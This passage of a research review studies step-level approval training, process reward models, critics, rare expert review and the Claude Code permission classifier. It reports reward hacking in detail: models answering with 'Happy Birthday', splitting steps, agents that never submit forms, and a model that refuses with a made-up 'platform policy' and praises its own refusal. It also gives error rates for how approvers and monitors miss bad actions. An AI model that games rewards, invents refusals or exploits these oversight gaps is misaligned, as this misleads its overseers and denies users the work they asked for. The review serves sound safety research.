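Suppose a model writes two planning steps, then a wrong calculation, then a reasonable follow-up. With $\gamma=1$, and leaving out the baseline that training normally subtracts, the rules reinforce the steps as follows:

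| Rule | First plan | Second plan | Wrong calculation | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The step's own score | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| Sum of this and later scores | 1.4 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Lowest score | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

Summing the step scores strongly reinforces the first plan even though the solution is wrong, and it discourages attempting a calculation. Cheng and colleagues found that models trained this way learned to write plans and never solve the problem. Under the minimum rule, training on a failed solution makes every step up to the mistake less likely, so good plans can't make up for a bad calculation.

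MONA would use the step's own score, as in the first row. This stops later scores from reinforcing a plan, but the myopic agent would still keep planning, because after two plans a third would score another 0.9, while a calculation might score −0.8. To prevent this, the approver would have to give the third plan a low score because it brings the agent no closer to an answer. MONA's approval is supposed to measure this kind of progress. But Cheng and colleagues' reward model was trained on human labels of whether each step was correct, and a redundant plan can be correct.

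### What taking the minimum repaired

Cheng and colleagues tested both rules on Qwen models with about 8,000 mathematics problems. With the sum, training of a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at step 25. By step 80, its average score on five benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. Checking the model's answers against the true answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

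With the minimum, training stayed stable for over 200 steps. But at about training step 270, the reward rose sharply while the share of correct answers fell. The model had begun answering mathematics problems with "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing at all. The reward model reads from left to right and scores each solution step without information about whether anything follows, so it did not penalize a polite opening. This kind of hacking occurred in every experiment that used step scores alone.

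Combining the minimum with true-answer checks on a tenth of the problems kept training stable. The resulting model averaged 53.3% on the five benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for one trained with true-answer checks on every problem and no step scores. Most of this gain came from a single benchmark, so the improved stability is the more convincing result. It also agrees with Rentschler and Roberts, who found that showing an evaluator the right answer in a tenth of its prompts prevented a similar collapse.

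Cheng and colleagues also tried comparing each solution with the average score per step of other solutions. This penalised solutions with more steps, so the model learned to write everything as one step, which left no separate steps to score. An approver with a similar bias could push an agent towards large actions, which are the hardest to check.

The answer checks were not completely reliable either. In another run, the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores. The model began producing long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker marked as correct, and training collapsed four training steps later, at step 365. The researchers tried giving no reward to solutions that a repetition measure flagged, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the measure missed.

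### Splitting steps and merging them

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found that models can also exploit the number of steps. Their reward model writes out its checks of each step and then gives a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. In one design, the reward combined the share of correct steps with the verdict:

$$R=0.4\,\frac{k}{n}+0.6\,y$$

Here $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct according to the reward model, and $y$ is 1 for a "yes" verdict and 0 for a "no". A wrong solution with three good steps and one bad one gets a reward of 0.30. If the policy splits the three good steps into thirty trivial ones, the reward rises to 0.39. The policy learned to split steps this way, and its reward rose steadily during training. However, this reward design gave the worst test results of the four tested.

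A different design divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and the model learned to merge its entire solution into one step to collect the full reward. Both hacks are possible because the model decides where its steps begin and end. An agent that can choose how much to do in one action could do the same, so a developer using step-level approval should probably set the step boundaries outside the agent's control. Even if each step is limited to a single command or message, the agent can still make it longer.

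Myopic training would remove only part of the incentive to split steps. A MONA agent gains nothing at the current step from having more steps to score later, but it may still choose a trivial step if that is the safest way to earn approval now. So the approver still has to judge progress as well as correctness.

Models also learned to append an unrelated problem that they had already solved. The reward model scored this solution instead of the real one and gave it full marks, while accuracy on the test problems fell to almost zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by requiring exactly one answer and allowing nothing after it. This fix is simple and seems reliable for mathematics, but it depends on a fixed answer format, which an agent's message to a supplier doesn't have.

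The simplest design, which used only the final verdict as the reward, worked well. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained with the answer key. A more selective rule, which reinforced a step only if the verdict on that step agreed with the verdict on the whole solution, did about three points better in a comparison on three of the benchmarks. However, models trained with this rule split their steps unless the researchers penalised extra ones.

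On the same three benchmarks, training reached 41.1% accuracy when the reward model wrote a reason for each step's verdict, but only 34.0% when it gave verdicts without reasons. This is some evidence for having an approver examine an action in writing before scoring it, even without a separate critic. It also suggests that step-by-step checks can be more useful as notes for one overall judgement than as separate rewards.

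Rahman and colleagues' reward model was itself trained on labels from a kind of ensemble. Another model checked each solution sixteen times, and the majority verdict on each step became the label. This worked better than labels from a single check. But when the researchers rewarded the policy for agreeing with the majority of its own sixteen solutions, it learned to give the same wrong answer every time, and training collapsed after 150 steps. The policy could not influence the reward model's labels, because the checks behind them were finished before policy training began.

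Without such safeguards, reward can far exceed quality. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on process rewards alone, and its reward rose above 0.9 while its accuracy stayed below 4%. The low accuracy isn't surprising, because the problems were hard for a model of that size, but the reward didn't reflect it.

### Agents that never finish

Similar problems appear when the steps are real actions. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons about reinforcement learning, agents that earn a separate reward for each step on a website learn to keep filling in form fields and never submit the form. Withholding every step reward until the agent succeeds doesn't work either, because a new agent always fails and gets nothing to learn from. The collection recommends always rewarding safe behaviour and correct structure, judging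 progress by checking the website's actual state, and making rewards for efficiency depend on reaching the goal.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports a milder version in a video-editing agent. A judge scored each turn, and after 30 training updates its scores kept rising while outcome quality fell. The agent continued to gather evidence with its tools but often stopped before committing to a final edit. Reducing the weight of the turn scores to zero between updates 20 and 30, then training on outcomes alone, fixed this. The resulting agent did about as well on three task types as one trained only on outcomes (0.568 against 0.559) and improved more on a fourth.

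A developer using MONA can't copy this fix, because training on final outcomes would restore the incentive for multi-step hacks. Without an outcome reward, the approver has to recognise when gathering more evidence is pointless. A critic could help by pointing out that the agent already has what it needs, or that it has filled in the same field twice. To do this, the critic must compare the action with finishing the task, not just check it for errors.

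### Critics that grade an agent's actions

Studies of critics for agents mostly measure whether the agent completes its task. Task completion can show whether a critic gives useful advice, but a critic that helps an honest agent may still be easy to mislead.

Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Lighthouse of Language*, had a small Llama model propose five candidate actions at each step. A critic judged whether each action was possible, efficient and useful for the task, gave it a grade from "Excellent" to "Very Poor", and suggested improvements. The agent then wrote its final action. The researchers tested this in a simulated online shop, a text-based science environment and a crafting game, without retraining the agent:

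| Critic | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 12.7 |
| The agent itself | 10.2 |
| A model that only scores actions | 23.6 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3 |
| A small Llama model trained as a critic | 61.4 |

The researchers trained the critic on critiques that GPT-4 wrote with access to an expert's solution, using only critiques from runs in which the agent succeeded. A small model trained this way gave much better advice than a larger general-purpose model. When the agent criticized its own actions, it performed slightly worse.

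The critic probably succeeded largely because it knew these particular environments. It suggests better actions as well as finding faults, so it can pass on what it learned from the expert. Yang and colleagues also took some training tasks from the science environment's test set, which may have inflated the score there. When they trained the agent itself on expert examples, it averaged 51.7 without a critic. A step-level approver would have no expert solution to learn from on an unfamiliar task.

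*ProCeedRL* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a critic during training to score each step from 0 to 10 and explain the score. If the score was 3 or lower, the agent went back and replaced the action with a better one. Half of the training runs used this process, and half ran without intervention. The critic changed the examples the agent learned from but not its reward, which still depended on whether the agent completed the whole task.

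This arrangement gives the agent little direct incentive to impress the critic, but it also prevents the experiment from testing the critic as an approver. The critic normally saw an action's result before scoring it, but MONA's approval must not depend on that result. For actions that can't be undone, Gao and colleagues propose judging the action without its result, as a step-level approver always has to do.

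The gains in task success were modest. On simulated household tasks, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 51.4% of the time after training with the critic and 45.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning. In unfamiliar settings, the figures were 55.2% and 53.2%. A smaller model gained less than two points on familiar tasks and did slightly worse on unfamiliar ones. On questions that required web searches, a version that sent the agent back more often did worse than the main version on all five benchmarks, so a critic that objects too readily may hurt performance.

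### A critic that can reject an action

The study closest to an approval gate had less favourable results. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 50 planning tasks, such as stacking blocks, assigning hospital beds and balancing the load on servers. A hidden formal model of each task determined whether each action was possible. An impossible action, such as assigning work to a full server, ended the episode.

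In one version, a second copy of the agent's model reviewed every action before the agent could carry it out. The critic saw the same history as the agent. If it rejected an action, it gave its reason and the agent tried again, with each attempt counting against a limited budget. On tasks that had a solution, the results over four models were:

| | Without a critic | With a critic |
|---|---|---|
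| An impossible action ended the episode | 67% | 66% |
| The agent ran out of attempts | 0.6% | 15% |
| The agent solved the task | 23% | 19% |

The difference in success could be due to chance, since each model attempted only 40 solvable tasks in each version. The models, from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families, are also old, and newer ones would presumably make fewer mistakes. But the critic clearly didn't prevent many impossible actions, and the actions it rejected used up attempts. It also nearly doubled token use. On the ten tasks that had no solution, the four models recognised this in five of their forty attempts without a critic, and in none with one.

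Since the agent could carry out only approved actions, the critic must have approved an impossible action in about two thirds of the episodes on solvable tasks. This result measures how often the critic's approval was wrong, which the other two studies don't. It isn't evidence of approval gaming, because nobody had trained the agents to get past the critic. But an agent trained on this critic's verdicts would have earned approval for many actions that couldn't work.

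The critic couldn't look up the current state of the task, and the agents checked it before only about 7% of their actions. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend replacing the critic's judgement with a formal validator that blocks impossible actions. It would block every assignment to a full server, but not a permitted assignment that does nothing to help with the task.

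## Rare expert review and automated approval in deployed agents

An approver that checks every action has to be fast and cheap to run. An expert who spends an hour on one action will notice more, but can review only a tiny share of what an agent does. Christiano proposed a way to use such an expert in *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on the website Arbital. Before each decision, there is perhaps a 0.001% chance that the system sends the context to a person for a verdict. The verdict can arrive long after the decision, because the system always acts on its own prediction of what the person would say.

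At that rate the person reviews one decision in 100,000, so one reviewer could oversee thousands of machines and still think carefully about each case. The system can't tell which decisions will be reviewed, so it can't behave well only on those. Mistakes can still happen if the prediction is wrong or if the reviewer would have made the same mistake.

In approval training, the automated approver acts as the predictor. It scores every action, and the expert checks a few. The expert's verdict can correct the approver's scores or carry a penalty that removes the incentive for gaming. Either way, the expert has to judge the action without seeing how the task turned out, as MONA requires of any approver. This takes some discipline, because an expert with an hour to spare could easily look up the outcome.

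### Correcting the cheap approver

Suppose the automated approver gives the hard-coded sorting program a score of 1 and an expert would give it 0. If the expert reviews 2% of actions and replaces only those scores, the program still receives 0.98 on average, so the agent has almost as much incentive to write it as it would without expert review.

A developer can make rare reviews count for more by scaling up each correction. Let $s$ be the approver's score, $v$ the expert's verdict and $p$ the probability of review. The reward is $s$ for an unreviewed action, and for a reviewed one it is

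$$s+\frac{v-s}{p}$$

The sorting program then earns 1 in 98% of cases and −49 in the other 2%, which averages to 0, the expert's value for it. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), which studies how to allocate a limited number of strong checks, calls this an inverse-propensity correction and treats it as one of the natural defaults. The correction is right on average but very noisy.

Alternatively, each verdict can change the approver, so that one expert label affects many later scores. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) uses a few human annotations to fit a small statistical model on top of a language-model judge's ratings. Pasting the annotated examples into the judge's prompt performed poorly by comparison. *MemReward* (2026) links questions, reasoning and answers in a graph, so that an unlabelled answer can inherit a reward from similar labelled ones. Qwen models trained this way with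 true rewards for 20% of their answers did nearly as well as models with true rewards for all of them.

That is a useful saving, but 20% is ten times the review rate in the example above and far too much for an expert who needs an hour per action. This kind of correction also works only if the approver's future mistakes resemble those the expert has already seen.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

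A penalty doesn't require the approver to learn anything. Let $g$ be what the agent gains by gaming when nobody catches it, $q$ the chance that a review exposes a misleading action, and $L$ the penalty. Gaming stops paying when

$$pqL>(1-pq)\,g$$

With $p$ at 2%, $q$ at 80% and $g$ at 1, the chance of being caught is 1.6% and $L$ has to exceed 61.5. (With a perfect expert it would have to exceed 49, the same number as in the correction above, which is really a penalty under another name.) The penalty can be much smaller if reviews are more common:

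| Share of actions reviewed | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 61.5 |
| 10% | 11.5 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 62.5% | 1 |

The calculation assumes that the agent responds to its average reward, however unevenly that reward arrives, but a learning algorithm learns only from samples. An agent that games 100 times has a 20% chance of never being caught, in which case training reinforces the gaming every time. Suppose the developer sets the penalty at 70, so that gaming loses 0.14 on average. The reward for gaming then has a standard deviation of about 8.9, and the average loss would reach two standard errors only after roughly 17,000 gamed actions.

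Many algorithms also rescale rewards, which can remove the effect of making a penalty larger. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, compares several attempts at the same task, subtracts their average reward and usually divides by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts in a group use the same hack and the expert catches one. After rescaling, the caught attempt gets −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each, whether the penalty was 1 or 61.5. Training therefore discourages the hack in the caught attempt but encourages it in the other seven. If an algorithm instead keeps the penalty at full size, one update can discourage everything about the caught action, including the parts that were fine.

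Experts also make mistakes, and a large penalty makes those mistakes more harmful. If they wrongly condemn 5% of the good actions they review, then at $p=2\%$ and $L=61.5$ a good action loses 0.06 on average. That is tolerable if a good action earns about 1. But experts will probably condemn unfamiliar actions more often. If they condemn 40% of good but unusual actions, each loses 0.49 on average, and the agent will do better with a routine action worth only 0.6. Reviewing more often with a smaller penalty hardly helps. At a 25% review rate and a penalty of 4, the unusual action still loses 0.40. Reducing this loss requires better reviewers, or an automated approver that leaves the agent less to gain from bad actions.

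### Spending a limited budget of strong checks

Most experiments on this question replace the expert with a strong automatic check. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows how badly training can fail with only a weak check. A small Qwen model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the checker compared only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. The model started from an equal mix of correct answers and copied hints. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on new prompts, but only 2.2% of them were correct.

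Almost any review would have exposed this, because nearly every accepted answer was a hack. Noticing it earlier is harder. If one action in a thousand is misleading, reviewing a random 2% of actions with an 80% catch rate finds, on average, one misleading action for every 62,500 actions the agent takes.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* looks for a better way to use a limited review budget. A model writes several programs for each LeetCode problem, weak tests score them, and a stronger verifier can check only some of the programs that pass. The best-performing design checks whole groups of programs, starting with the groups where the fewest passed, because training reinforces a hack more strongly when few other programs pass. If only one program in a group of eight passes, it scores 0.875 above the group's average. If seven pass, each scores only 0.125 above it, so a hack that passes alone is reinforced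 seven times as strongly, before any rescaling.

The reward for a caught hack mattered as much as the choice of groups. Suppose a pass normally earns 1 and a failure 0, and the only passing program in a group of eight is a hack. If the verifier lowers its reward to 0, all eight programs have the same reward and the group provides no training signal. If the hack gets −1, it falls below the seven failures and becomes less likely. Checking the low-pass groups removed hacking with half the labels when caught hacks got −1, but worked no better than checking groups at random when they got 0.

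This penalty is tiny compared with 61.5. It can work because the verifier checks every passing program in a chosen group, so no uncaught copies of a hack remain in that group to be reinforced. The same design would suit step-level approval if the agent samples several candidate actions at each step. The expert would examine all the highly scored candidates at a few steps instead of single actions scattered over the whole run. But an expert reading plans is slower and less reliable than a stronger set of tests, and nobody seems to have tried this design with an expert.

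### Random or triggered review

Disagreement among approvers is another way to choose what to review. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) uses a reward model that needs little compute by default and sends uncertain cases to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. For the same number of calls to the large model, this did better than sending cases at random. The result is compatible with the less encouraging work on training examples that Afrin and Shihab cite, since a strong judge can settle an uncertain case even if training on its verdict does little to improve the reward model on other cases.

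Every trigger for expert review misses some bad actions, and training will tend to push the agent toward them. Relying on disagreement among approvers misses actions that they all overrate. Relying on a critic's objections misses flaws the critic doesn't notice, and a critic that nitpicks will use up the expert's time on good work. Reviewing only high-stakes actions misses small hacks that the agent repeats hundreds of times. It also depends on somebody estimating the stakes, so an agent could gain by making an action look minor.

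If ten of 1,000 actions are misleading and an expert can review 20, a random review will include 0.2 misleading actions on average. If the approvers disagree about 40 actions, five of them misleading, and the expert reviews a random half of those, the average rises to 2.5, more than ten times as many. But the expert never reviews the other five misleading actions, because the approvers agree about them, so for those $p$ is zero and no penalty is large enough.

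Keeping part of the budget random therefore seems wise. With ten of the 20 reviews chosen at random, every action has at least a 1% chance of review, and a penalty of 124 would deter even the hacks that set off no trigger. Such a penalty has all the problems described above, so the random reviews are probably less useful for deterrence than for measuring how much the trigger misses, which only they can do.

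### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Software developers already use step-level approvers. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code asks permission before it runs a command, and either the user or a model approves or blocks it. These verdicts usually aren't used to train the agent, but their error rates are still informative, because a reward based on the same verdicts would contain the same errors.

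Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the model-based version. The agent can read files, and edit files inside the project, without approval. Most other actions go to a classifier, originally built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier's first stage outputs a single word and errs on the side of blocking. A second stage runs only if the first flags the action, and it reasons about the action before making the final decision.

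Anthropic tested both stages on ordinary actions by its own staff, on real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on synthetic attempts to leak data:

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions approved (of 52) | Data leaks approved (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

This is triggered review in practice. The second stage reviews only the actions that the first has flagged, so it can release good actions but can't catch bad ones that the first let through. It cut false blocks by a factor of about twenty but more than doubled the misses.

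The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, one user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the history of a shared branch.

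The developers withhold Claude's explanations from the classifier because a persuasive one might lead it to make a bad decision. They also withhold the results of earlier commands, which may contain planted instructions. When they included both, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions, which supports Farquhar and colleagues' warning about letting an agent explain its action to the overseer. Without this information, however, the classifier can't always determine whose files or jobs a command will affect.

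### How people approve

Human approval is less careful than it sounds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a perfectly careful user might approve just as many. Nearly half of active command-line users had also written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, which is stronger evidence.

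A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have harmed them less than a real user, and Anthropic sells the classifier. These limitations are unlikely to account for the whole 75-point gap.

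Rare review has to be careful, because the deterrence formula requires a larger penalty when reviewers miss more misleading actions. Using these figures, with 2% of actions reviewed, the penalty would need to be about 367 for a reviewer who catches 13.6% of misleading actions and 999 for one who catches 5%.

Users reject plans much more often, turning down 39% of those Claude presents. Some of these rejections must be about taste or design rather than safety, but people seem to pay attention when a decision is large and comes up only occasionally. Christiano's proposal also relies on people paying attention to such decisions.

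Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

### What the approver needs to know

An independent test produced much worse figures. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Claude Code's automatic approver let through 54% of the actions that went beyond the task's permitted scope, Codex's let through 93%, and Qwen Code's let through 80%. The approvers blocked permitted actions about as often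 as forbidden ones.

Most of this was not poor judgement. In one task, the user asks for old experiment files to be deleted without mentioning that only the user's own files are fair game. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files and the approver agrees. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules of this kind, which appeared neither in the request nor in the output of any command. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the permitted scope and put the same actions to the approvers again:

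| Coding agent | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Using a stronger model didn't make up for the missing sentence. Misses didn't fall in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code they fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, and Claude Code blocks the action when it gets no answer. Showing approvers the output of earlier commands also didn't help overall at first, but once the scope was explicit, it cut misses in a common test procedure from 9% to 2%.

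Codex's remaining errors show the weakness of judging actions by their stakes. Its approver rates each action on how well the user has authorised it and how risky it is. In one run with explicit rules, the approver rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

The sentence stating the scope also helped the agents, and none of the three proposed an out-of-scope action when they reran the 128 tasks with it. The benchmark is deliberately ambiguous and its scope statements come from the answer key, so real users will write worse ones. Still, an expert reviewer who notices that a rule is missing could do more good by writing it down than by penalising the agent for breaking it.

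Even an approver that knows the rules cannot always tell what a command will do. The command `make clean` usually deletes temporary files, but a project's build file can define it to delete the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, an approver that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace before deciding. Caper records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model rejects the command, the system restores the workspace.

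Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool deletes or overwrites a protected file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of these tasks with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was safe. Approvers that read only the text tended to block both the harmful and safe versions. Observing a command's effects reduced both harm and false blocks, while asking a model to predict them reduced only harm.

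Caper resembles Shah's suggestion of showing the overseer each action's immediate result. It works only for effects that stay inside the isolated copy, so it couldn't test a message to a supplier. In training, it would also give the agent an incentive to write commands that behave well during the trial run and do something else later.

### From gate to reward

None of these studies trained an agent on the approver's verdicts, so the error rates describe actions that nobody had optimized to get past it. Ordinary use still adds a little of this pressure, because Claude receives the reason for a block and tries another route. Claude Code hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each bad action, an agent that made three attempts at the same bad outcome would succeed 43% of the time. That figure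 is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and Claude is supposed to look for a safer path after a block.

A verdict that works well for gating actions may also be a poor basis for training penalties. Suppose one action in a thousand is overeager. In 10,000 actions, a classifier with Anthropic's error rates would correctly block about eight and wrongly block about 40. This is acceptable for a gate, because the agent usually needs only one retry after a wrong block. But if each block led to a large penalty in training, five out of six penalties would fall on good actions.

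## Whether gaming falls or moves elsewhere

An approver's error rate on today's actions doesn't predict how often an agent will fool it after training. Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 actions are misleading, and an approver passes 60 of those when working alone but 20 with a critic. If training against the assisted approver raises the number of misleading actions to 300 and the pass rate stays at 20%, 60 get through again. The pass rate would probably rise too, because training reinforces the misleading actions that pass.

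The critic may still have been worth having, since training against the approver alone would also have changed the agent. The third row below supposes that this change would have been worse:

| Agent and approver | Misleading actions | Share passed | Number passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, approver alone | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Before training, with a critic | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| After training against the approver alone | 400 | 75% | 300 |
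| After training against the approver with a critic | 300 | 20% | 60 |

The critic's effect on training is the difference between the last two rows, or 240 fewer mistaken approvals. Counting mistaken approvals requires a measure of quality that the agent never trained against, such as an answer key.

To see whether gaming has moved, the grader also has to sort the mistakes by kind. If misleading actions of kind $k$ make up a share $m_k$ of all the agent's actions, and the approver passes a share $f_k$ of them, then

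$$\text{mistaken approvals per 1,000 actions}=1000\sum_k m_k f_k$$

Suppose the 300 mistaken approvals in the third row are 290 programs that hard-code their answers and 10 that read them from a file, while the 60 in the fourth row are 5 that hard-code and 55 that read from a file. The critic eliminated 285 hard-coding approvals, but file-reading approvals rose by 45, so about 16% of the gaming moved and the rest disappeared. At 100%, the total number of mistaken approvals would be unchanged. This percentage counts all mistakes equally, so a developer should also check whether the new kind does more harm.

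Gaming can move to at least four places:

- **Errors that the critic and approver share.** All the reward models in Google's ensembles rewarded news summaries that left out numbers.
- **The critic's own persuasion.** Without a word limit, the critic trained by Kenton and colleagues learned to win almost every debate with long critiques.
- **Actions nobody reviews.** The second stage of Claude Code's classifier never sees the bad actions that the first stage lets through.
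- **Qualities nobody scores.** In the test-driven coding task, the grader ignored coverage, and the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times.

### Blocking one flaw or improving the whole judge

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) directly tested, on a small scale, whether gaming moves elsewhere. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, using language models as judges to compare its answers with the correct ones. Such judges sometimes accept junk like a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". The model almost never wrote junk on its own, so the researchers first taught it to produce 14 kinds occasionally.

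For each kind, $m_k f_k$ in the formula above is how often the model produced it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. The model learned to exploit a flaw in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 it started with the kind that had the highest $m_k f_k$.

The researchers then repeated two of these runs with a rule that rejected the junk the model had exploited. The model exploited a different kind of junk instead, starting 10 training steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. By contrast, in six runs of 300 steps, the model did not exploit a judge that accepted almost no junk of any kind.

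A better judge also helped in Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues' *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen models to answer medical and science questions, using a verifier model to credit each answer for the criteria it met on a list. A separate panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results. With a weak verifier, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

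Overall, the weak verifier gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the stronger one. The mix of errors was nearly the same with both and hardly changed during training. For instance, about a third of the wrong credits went to answers that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. The stronger verifier therefore reduced gaming without shifting it from one of these kinds of error to another.

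But training also made answers worse in ways the criteria didn't cover. On medical questions, even after training with the stronger verifier, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the criteria. Without the criteria, it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. This may be because the criteria put about 90% of their weight on things an answer should contain and very little on things it should avoid.

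The stronger verifier also reduced the damage to overall quality, which fell by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.26 with the weak verifier. This suggests that the stronger verifier did not simply move the gaming to qualities nobody scored.

### An agent that learned to refuse

A separate grader is useful only if the agent's tricks don't work on it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen models as judges to imitate its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others, trained on its reasoning, reasoned first. They then trained three small models to follow everyday instructions, using one of these judges to provide the reward, and had gpt-oss-120b grade the models'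 answers to 1,000 new instructions.

On fixed answers, the judges looked about equally good. A 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason agreed with the large judge slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). In training, scores from the large judge eventually fell with the smallest reasoning judge and with every judge that didn't reason. Using a bigger non-reasoning judge only delayed the fall. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

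Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found the same gaming strategy throughout. A developer who looked only at the scores would have missed it and concluded that reasoning judges had solved the problem. Asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the model replied that "platform policy" prevented it from writing text. It then added a false end-of-response marker, praised itself for having "correctly refused the task", and made up a policy that forbade exactly what the user had asked for.

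The strategy also worked on a judge outside the experiment. In Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama model scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's o3, 89.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts.

Another Llama model, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, did well on both parts (90.8% and 86.2%). It added invented requirements to the user's request and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own, which put the competing answer at a disadvantage.

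Liu and colleagues added rules against the refusal trick to the large judge's instructions, but the judge still didn't detect it. This may be partly because the small judges had inherited the large judge's weaknesses. When reasoning judges were trained without the large judge's reasoning, the models trained against them went back to ordinary hacks, which the large judge marked down. Inherited weaknesses don't explain why the trick also fooled GPT-4.1, so the weakness is probably common among language models. A person can easily see that a refusal isn't an essay, so having people read even a small sample of the outputs would have exposed this hack.

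### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou checked trained models against an answer key, which persuasion can't affect. Besides the Gemma runs, in which hacks against one judge carried over to another, Zhou trained Qwen models on school mathematics, with the model judging its own answers. The judge saw each answer and a short justification. The model had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers that the judge could approve.

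With a 4-billion-parameter model, two rounds of training raised the judge's approval rate from 72% to 94%. Accuracy stayed at about 20%, so the number of wrong answers hardly changed, unlike in the example with the critic. The judge approved 91% of the wrong answers, up from 65%, which raised mistaken approvals from about 515 to about 720 per 1,000 answers. The newly approved answers weren't longer or more elaborate, and their arithmetic was wrong.

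Zhou also proposes a limit on how far approval can exceed accuracy. Let $A$ be the agent's accuracy, $t$ the share of right answers that the judge passes and $f$ the share of wrong ones. The gap between the judge's approval rate and the accuracy is then

$$\big[A\,t+(1-A)f\big]-A=(1-A)f-A(1-t)\;\le\;1-A$$

The limit holds because a judge can't mistakenly approve more answers than the agent gets wrong. It implies that gaming has the most room to grow where the agent usually fails, and the results agree with this:

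| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap (points) | Gap after training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, no reasoning | 21% | 79 | 74 |
| 8B model, no reasoning | 32% | 68 | 62 |
| 4B model, with reasoning | 84% | 16 | 9 |
| 4B model, factual questions | 89% | 11 | −4 |

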